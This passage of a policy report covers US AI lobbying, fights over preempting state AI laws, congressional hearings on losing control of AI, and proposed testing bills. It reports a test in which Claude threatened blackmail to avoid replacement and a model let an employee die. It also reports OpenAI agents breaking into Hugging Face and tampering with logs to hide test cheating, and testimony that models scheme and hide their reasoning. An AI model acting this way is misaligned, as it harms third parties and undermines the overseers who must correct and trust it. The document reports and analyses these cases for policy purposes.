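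The ratio also leaves out some of the industry's influence. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hires its own lobbyists. Company executives testify before committees, and the industry has super PACs.

Company lobbying spending can't all be counted as opposition to the safety groups, because an Anthropic lobbyist who discusses safety standards with a senator might be asking for much the same thing as the AI Policy Network.

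### What the companies ask for

Government decisions about individual models became a commercial problem for AI companies in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic and its models went offline. The department acted out of concern about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Fable model, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The government also delayed OpenAI's latest model.

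Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, complained that the government was in effect writing letters to individual companies when it should have been making rules for all of them. His remark appears in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of *Financial Times* reporting. A company that receives such a letter has a practical reason to want a testing law, since it can plan for a known procedure, even a demanding one, more easily than for a sudden order.

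So far, federal testing of AI has mostly been voluntary. CAISI, the federal testing body, has agreements with developers to look for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May the administration was considering requiring government clearance before developers release a model, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. One official compared the idea to the approval of new drugs.

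OpenAI has moved some way towards binding rules. In March 2025 it proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 its lobbyists were discussing cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

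The companies also lobby on whether developers may publish their models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Restricting publication would hurt Meta, which publishes the parameters of some of its models, much more than Anthropic, which keeps its models' parameters private.

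The sharpest commercial conflict is over selling chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Anthropic has long argued in public for keeping advanced chips away from China. Both companies lobby on export controls, so a lobbying total for "the AI industry" combines their opposing efforts.

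Nvidia's position weakened in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The restrictions would help safety groups that want to slow the spread of frontier AI, but Congress is acting mainly out of concern about China.

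### The fight over state laws

The industry's most prominent request has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says the priority is a consistent standard across all fifty states. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gives the example of laws that require websites to verify ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He also says that differing rules cost small businesses the most.

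CCIA claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about economic growth. Schruers's point about conflicting duties is a stronger argument for preemption, although it supports harmonising the rules more than removing them.

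Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will override state rules without adding adequate federal ones. This matters for loss of control because state laws such as New York's RAISE Act cover developers' safety plans and the disclosure of major incidents, and federal law has no equivalent.

#### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, played a key role in stopping it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

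That autumn the administration and its allies tried again. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an industry-funded group launched a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law. An attempt to attach preemption to the defence bill also failed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), raised this objection immediately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department had not finished the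 required list of offending laws.

#### Development and use

The White House sent Congress a plan to limit state regulation of AI on 20 March 2026. States could keep enforcing general laws on fraud and child protection, and local authorities could still decide where data centres go. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or punish a developer for a third party's crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

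Under the March plan, a state could regulate a bank's use of a chatbot but not how a laboratory trains or contains a model. Rules against loss of control need to cover training and containment, so the plan would have removed the state powers most relevant to that risk while leaving many others alone.

Republican leaders also hoped to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports. This would have made preemption harder to vote against, but children's safety was one of the main reasons many legislators wanted to keep state laws.

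In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required audits and safety plans from the largest developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

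The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve general laws and protections for minors.

#### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, and on the 19th Trahan released an outline that would change the bill's preemption clause to override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal law does. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

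A federal floor would give the industry much less than it wanted, because companies would still have to comply with the strictest state's rules. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means. If one state required frequent audits and another required early incident reports, it might not be obvious which rule protected people more. Still, a floor would set a minimum standard for every state while letting New York or California go further.

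As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws generally. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. The industry has failed to win its main demand for now, but it can probably still block a strict alternative.

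Companies have had mixed results in the states too. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. That month, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI act, the state replaced it with a weaker one. EPIC complained that the new version had lost important testing requirements.

### Positions in autumn 2026

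OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, less than two months after it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company can support binding federal rules and also want them to preempt state laws, so its support is hard to interpret until the details of the rules are known.

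Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman said he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

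Neither man promised to slow down alone. Amodei's argument depends on competition, since a company that paused by itself might let a less careful rival take the lead. But competitors who agree to delay their products can break antitrust law, even for safety reasons, so OpenAI's lobbying for antitrust protection matters. A narrow exemption would let companies warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. An agreement on the pace of development would need a much broader one, and the government would have to make sure companies did not use it to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

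Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. In his view, companies can judge when to wait. That may work if a company notices a problem in time, but OpenAI missed several warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI announced an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, board oversight and external audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force and no penalty for a company that ignores an auditor. Anthropic and Meta could both sign because it did not settle their disagreement about pace.

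The accord could still be useful. Auditors would gain experience before a law required their work, and a company that had publicly accepted audits would find it awkward to call them impossible later. But Jason Green-Lowe objects that one company can defeat voluntary standards by ignoring them, and his objection applies fully to the accord. The accord also gives opponents of legislation a reason to wait.

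Amba Kak, of the research group AI Now Institute, argued in July that the industry's lobbying had led the government to rely on soft signals instead of enforceable rules. She also said the companies had had a good quarter because, although they lost badly over state laws, very little else had changed. The lack of regulation suits many of the companies, but Congress also fails to pass bills on subjects with far fewer lobbyists.

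### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. They say the companies warn about loss of control so that governments will adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025 and called its warnings fear-mongering. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused companies of using frightening claims to get rid of freely available models.

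Safety rules can favour large companies. An audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large company can spread the cost more easily. A licence is a bigger barrier, because a regulator could refuse it or take a long time to decide.

There is also some evidence that companies lobby for rules that suit them. They want one national law, which is cheaper for them to follow, and they have enough lobbyists to influence its wording. Chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and antitrust protection could help the leading developers stay ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI made only one firm commitment in the September exchange, which was to admit outside evaluators. That commitment would not by itself delay a product.

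However, the proposed laws fit this accusation poorly. The strictest duties in the June draft applied only to developers that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and had trained the most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes almost every start-up. Big companies that wanted to burden their small rivals would presumably oppose such exemptions.

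Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that it had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its customers. Altman had given a similar answer in 2023, saying that rules should begin above a threshold of capability and leave start-ups and open-source models alone. Both replies are self-interested, but anyone can check them against the text of a bill.

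The warnings have also hurt the companies. After previews of Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, the administration considered vetting models before release because of them, and in June it acted against Anthropic. A company that only wanted to harm competitors would have been foolish to draw attention to its own product. This doesn't prove the companies are sincere, since alarming claims about a model's power also attract customers and investors.

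Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, makes nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's. "All of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," he told POGO. Both accusations could be true, but only of different companies. Steinhauser is closer to the truth about the industry's main campaign, which has tried for two years to remove state laws. But he exaggerates, since POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic has backed binding rules.

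Executives who believe advanced AI is dangerous may also prefer remedies that their companies can afford. That is much more plausible than the claim that companies invented the danger to crush start-ups, which little evidence supports. Scientists with nothing to sell, including Yoshua Bengio, give the same warning, and it could be true even if every company that repeats it has a commercial motive. Legislators can guard against companies' preference for affordable remedies by asking each company which rules it would accept for its own next model.

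Exempting small companies can also weaken a safety law. If the law applied only above a certain revenue, a well-funded laboratory that sold almost nothing could train a dangerous system without having to comply. A threshold based on training compute avoids this, but smaller developers will cross it as chips get cheaper, and the complaint that safety law burdens them will become more justified.

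## How loss of control is framed in congressional hearings

In 2023, witnesses were already telling Congress that people could lose control of AI, but they could offer only forecasts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and witnesses who testified that September could describe the break-in. At the September hearings, senators spent less time on whether the danger was real and more on who should pay for the damage, but they were still divided over whether tighter rules would help China.

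A hearing is weak evidence of what Congress will do. Members usually get five minutes each, and many use them to talk about their own bills. But unlike a private briefing, a hearing puts members' objections on the record.

### Five hearings compared

The table covers five selected hearings held between July 2023 and September 2026, so it can't show how often Congress discusses the subject.

| Hearing | Who raised loss of control | Evidence | Main frame | Remedy requested | How members replied |
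|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Stuart Russell | Expert forecasts | Extinction | Early safety rules and a kill switch | Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley drafted a framework of safeguards |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, September 2024 | Helen Toner | What people inside AI companies believed | Extinction | Enforceable rules for developers | Blumenthal feared acting too late, as Congress had on social media |
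| House China committee, June 2025 | Mark Beall, Jack Clark and several members | Laboratory tests | National security | Federal testing, chip controls, possible talks with China | Most asked how to win the race |
| House Homeland Security subcommittee, June 2026 | The chairman's opening statement concerned misuse | Models that find and exploit unknown software flaws | National security | Tests of hacking ability, early government access to models | The chairman supported the president's order on both |
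| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, September 2026 | Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn, Daniel Kokotajlo | The Hugging Face breach | Recent incidents | Outside evaluation, disclosure, liability | Hawley wanted liability, while others worried about China |

### From forecasts to laboratory tests

Sam Altman told the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology in May 2023 that his worst fear was that AI could cause significant harm to the world. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, recalled this at a later hearing and added that Altman had privately assured him that safeguards would prevent such harm (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). At the May hearing, Altman also answered a question about superhuman AI by talking about jobs.

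Two months later, Bengio was much more direct, telling the same subcommittee that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). He said it might happen if developers give an AI system a goal that includes or implies keeping itself running, which amounts to a survival instinct. If they specify the goal badly, a powerful enough system could exploit the loophole, with severe consequences. He thought people might have only a few chances to get this right, so waiting to correct mistakes until they happen would be too dangerous.

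Amodei placed a threat to all of humanity at the extreme end of a spectrum of problems. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into other computers, so his rule would have required their operators to shut them down.

In 2023 senators had to take the witnesses' warnings about loss of control on trust. These witnesses were eminent, but a sceptical senator could find other eminent scientists who thought the danger remote or imaginary.

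The subcommittee's hearing in September 2024 relied on insiders instead. Toner (2024), a Georgetown researcher who had sat on OpenAI's board, testified about the gap between what people said inside the leading AI companies and what they said in public. The gap was widest on artificial general intelligence, which many people in the companies expected to build and some thought could cause human extinction. Her testimony was useful evidence about the companies' sincerity, since a warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when employees repeat it in private, but it could not show that the employees were right.

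In June 2025 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Anthropic had asked its Claude Opus 4 model to work as an assistant at a fictional firm and given it emails implying that an executive was having an affair and would soon replace the model with another system. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless it stayed in use. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

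Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about another Anthropic test, in which a model let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Clark replied that the company studied its models in extreme circumstances, and said yes only after Krishnamoorthi pressed him.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies did this research and published it openly, increasingly in partnership with the government. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said it could, and that checking a single model for such hidden behaviour would take one of his teams about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. His doubt was reasonable, and Clark's first answer also depended on companies noticing dangerous behaviour and reporting it promptly, which OpenAI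 and Google did not always do in 2026.

### How the China committee heard the warning

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened the June 2025 hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", by describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have broken free of human control. He warned that China was trying to dominate AI, but also said that nobody should release an advanced system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe.

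Beall, who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, tried to separate the two dangers. He told members that the United States was in two races, the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems no matter who built them.

Most of his requests concerned competition with China. He wanted tighter chip controls, faster military adoption of AI and less bureaucracy. Only two requests dealt mainly with loss of control. He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to measure that risk and the risk of someone turning AI into a weapon. He also wanted Washington to consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, provided that each side could verify what the other was doing.

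This approach got superintelligence discussed in a committee that exists to compete with China, but also made it easy for members to take up Beall's first race and ignore the second. Of the 14 members who asked questions, four (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Jill Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran) asked about AI systems acting against people or beyond their control. The others asked mainly about chips, energy, jobs, data centres and regulation.

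Dusty Johnson's remark that the hearing had scared many members is also less impressive in context, because the AI Policy Network had frightened him at least partly about China. He went on to say that losing the race could trigger a global crisis and that the United States had to win, and then asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad.

Johnson later suggested that safety and speed were conflicting values. Clark disagreed and compared safety research to airbags and seat belts, which helped manufacturers sell more cars. The comparison works better for defects that annoy or injure customers than for loss of control. Most victims of a loss of control would never have bought the product, and a developer could gain customers with a more capable system while increasing the danger to everybody else.

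Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, was more worried that the United States would go too slowly. He suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" about risks in China. This was wrong, or at least much too strong. Wasil and Durgin had already collected Chinese examples, including a paper by Peking University scientists who thought an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese technical standard also called for providers to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection doesn't show how widespread or influential such concern was.

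Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, made the clearest case that nobody would win a race to build something uncontrollable. She asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out by then, so she requested written answers, and no witness discussed the question in public.

Moran, a Texas Republican, noted that AI systems might soon carry out their own research. Clark told him that nobody would want a system to design its successor if that system occasionally tried blackmail. Beall considered a system's ability to build its own successors the red line where the danger started. Moran agreed that this line was critical, then repeated that the United States had to win.

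He has since become one of the more active Republicans on the subject. After the Hugging Face breach, he and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 he became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members and plans to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress. The breach is at least as good an explanation for his activity as Beall and Clark's testimony.

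A year after the China committee's hearing, members of a House Homeland Security subcommittee still discussed advanced AI mainly as a weapon. On 4 June 2026 they questioned witnesses from Google, an industry safety body, a security start-up and a digital rights group, according to Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The chairman, Andy Ogles, said models could now find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own. In his opening statement, which the subcommittee released, he asked people to imagine a Chinese state hacker with such a model. He also feared that a foreign adversary would copy an American model and remove its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons.

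Two days earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to develop classified tests of AI hacking ability. Beall had asked for classified tests too, but he wanted them to cover loss of control. Six weeks after the hearing, Hugging Face disclosed an attack in which no hostile government had directed the models.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley held his hearing on 30 September 2026, in a subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management and the District of Columbia. Its full title was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The title combines national security with the summer's incidents and does not mention superintelligence. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined.

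Painter, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave the most detailed evidence. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test, including by interfering with logs.

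The attempts to hide the cheating are better evidence about loss of control than the hacking itself, because the agents were deceiving their own developer. Painter also described a more passive danger, which is that agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

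Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said that models were already scheming, by which he meant knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. He called these incidents "warning shots". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers had found that one OpenAI model's written reasoning was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand it. Developers could train other models to translate, but he thought this would be brittle.

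The witnesses asked for different things. Hobbhahn wanted better monitoring, a guarantee that people could still inspect a model's reasoning, and independent evaluations throughout its development, which would cover the testing stage, when the Hugging Face breach began. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what models could do, how well safeguards worked, and any incidents. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how many incidents had gone unreported, and publishing more would help with that.

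#### Hawley's case for liability

Hawley repeatedly raised liability. He compared AI developers to other manufacturers and said, "if you break it, you pay for it." This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His argument was well suited to Congress because a senator could accept it without believing any forecast about superintelligence.

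Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought people might already be able to sue under state negligence and product liability law, but expected years of confusing cases. The first was filed the day before, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

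Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) had argued in August that the attack would have been a felony if a human had carried it out. That is probably true, but a prosecutor would have struggled to find a human who intended it. Ohm suggested making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

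Liability works for an incident like the Hugging Face breach, where there is a victim, a repair bill and a company that can afford to pay. The threat of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to be careful. But a court could not compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control, and liability gives a developer no extra reason to prevent a disaster larger than one that would already bankrupt it. Hobbhahn's evaluations address that kind of danger better, although a company could treat them as a formality unless somebody had the power to act on the results.

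The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord that AI companies had signed the day before, saying they could simply stop being "morally bound".

The New York City Council learned more from the companies the following Monday, when representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google answered questions in public. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the council's speaker asked them to estimate the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it hardly mattered whether the chance was 1 per cent or 20 because neither was acceptable. Her answer raises the awkward question of why a company would continue if it can't say the risk is below those levels.

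### Whether any country could keep control

Between 2025 and 2026, more members of Congress began to doubt that winning the race with China would make the United States safe, but the change was partial. At Hawley's hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because American limits could give China an advantage if China did not adopt similar ones. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did.

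Gallego challenged them, saying he found it hard to believe that Beijing, which had severely restricted the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He was suggesting that Beijing had its own reasons to prevent loss of control, whereas Tokuda had asked in 2025 whether loss of control anywhere would endanger everyone.

The evidence Wasil and Durgin collected partly supports Gallego. Chinese officials had worried about AI that deceives people or copies itself, though they had also worried about politically unacceptable content. But a government can strictly control public chatbots and still let a military laboratory take large risks in secret. Ernst's objection therefore holds unless the two countries can check on each other, which is why Beall made verification a condition of talks.

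Tokuda's argument is stronger because it does not depend on guessing Beijing's intentions. Someone who accepts it could still want America to lead because they think American developers would be more careful. Clark took roughly this view in 2025 when he said the risk was manageable in the United States but not in China. After the summer of 2026, it became harder to argue that American companies had the risk under control.

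At the New York hearing, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, applied the national security argument to domestic AI. He said the country was building "our own adversary here at home", meaning AI that does not share its makers' goals. A member who thinks mainly in terms of foreign threats can then take loss of control seriously as a national security issue.

China remains a subject of congressional hearings. In early December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, which lawmakers feared could have helped Beijing obtain more powerful chips. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used the case to argue that technology executives could not police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Safety campaigners also want binding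 rules, but a scandal about chips is more likely to lead to export controls than to limits on what American developers may build.

### Geoffrey Hinton's closed briefing

Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, privately briefed members of Congress on 16 September 2026. Bernie Sanders had invited him, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. They had an hour, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

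Before the briefing, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Sanders was presenting it as bipartisan. Nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean report that draws on NBC News.

Reporters asked Hinton afterwards how long Congress had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl" and said AI was now designing better AI, which would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

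Warren said only minutes were left to gain meaningful control over agents that were starting to copy themselves. Kennedy thought that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior and independent species would be serious, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who now co-chairs the new caucus, made a similar argument in 2024 with odds of one in a thousand.

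Members of Congress can accept arguments of this kind without settling a dispute among experts. The arguments are a good reason to investigate a danger and take precautions that have few drawbacks. They do not show which precautions with serious drawbacks Congress should take, and someone could use the same reasoning against slowing down, by claiming a 1 per cent chance that China would use a lead in AI to dominate the world.

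HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) pointed out that the session was a briefing and not a formal hearing, so there was no transcript or sworn testimony. The public knows about it only from what participants chose to tell journalists. Hinton's warning still reached a large audience, but the public accounts leave out how members responded at the briefing, including whether anyone challenged his one-year deadline or asked what evidence it rested on.

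Hinton said that recursive self-improvement was already happening. Two weeks later, Hobbhahn told the Senate that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, which implied that they did not have them yet. The two men may have meant different things, so it would have been useful to challenge Hinton. In an open hearing, a member could have asked him to explain, and outside experts could have checked his answer.

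In a closed briefing, members can admit ignorance without an opponent using it in a campaign advertisement, and they have less reason to make speeches. Sanders was also in the Senate minority, so he could not call a committee hearing on his own. But a private session would have been more useful to everybody else if the speakers had published written statements. Participants in the Senate's closed AI forums of 2023 did, so the public could compare their arguments without hearing the discussion.

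### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think lawmakers should spend less time on extinction because AI is already hurting people. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, made this case in March 2023. They were responding to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from exploited workers, the use of people's data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Mitchell later testified at the same September 2024 hearing as Toner.

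Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also wanted less alarm. Before speaking at a Senate forum in December 2023, she said policymakers should remain "clear-eyed in discussions around doomsday scenarios", according to ITIF's *Senate AI Forums Wrap for 2023 This Week* (2023). Her caution is compatible with few new rules, whereas Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulators to be much tougher on the companies. A member who repeats the objection may therefore want more regulation or less.

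Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, registering their methods and hypotheses in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

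This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can worry about two problems at once, but a committee that spends a day on rogue agents can't spend the same day on discrimination by hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing a Nobel laureate in person or meeting a lobbyist several times. And the experiments measured concern, whereas the critics mostly care about which laws get passed and which research gets funded.

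The hearings give the critics only limited support. At the China committee in 2025, Shontel Brown and Ro Khanna spent much of their time asking about jobs, and Krishnamoorthi complained about a therapy chatbot before he turned to *The Matrix*. Members of another House subcommittee covered a similar range of subjects at a roundtable in April 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). They worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, about faked pornography, and about whether a military AI system might refuse to use lethal force on moral grounds. In these sessions, members still discussed present harms when someone raised the risk of extinction. In 2025, the China committee spent far more time on competition with China than on extinction.

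Hawley's hearing even gave some publicity to an ordinary problem, poorly monitored utility networks. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided a human attacker towards the controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default login details. Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Congress could help them without settling any argument about superintelligence, but the critics would have a point if it passed a law on rogue agents and did nothing for the utilities.

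## Bills in Congress on evaluation, licensing and a ban

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed measures on loss of control ranging from compulsory testing to a permanent ban on superintelligence. None had become law. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

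Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025, well before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request, and could not put the model on the market unless they complied. Companies that broke the rules would face steep daily fines.

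The department would have to start testing within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and some of the tests would be classified. Testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, "scheming behavior", weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties or competition. This wide range let the sponsors appeal to colleagues who had no interest in rogue AI. In the statements that Biometric Update quoted, both senators talked about civil liberties and jobs, and neither mentioned loss of control.

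The programme would mainly produce information, which the department would use to plan a permanent system of federal oversight. Congress could then decide later what developers should have to prove. The bill's very broad definition of loss of control is therefore less of a problem than it would be in a ban, which could carry prison sentences. If the definition includes a system that merely exceeds its designers' intentions, testers will study some harmless behaviour along with the dangerous kind.

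The compute threshold could cause more trouble because it would be hard to change. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That protects small companies from an ambitious regulator. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold long before Congress agreed to lower it. Testing models before sale would also do little to prevent accidents during a company's own experiments.

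The AI Policy Network, which has lobbied on the bill, wants federal testing of advanced AI, so it presumably supports it.

### Three bills for frontier developers

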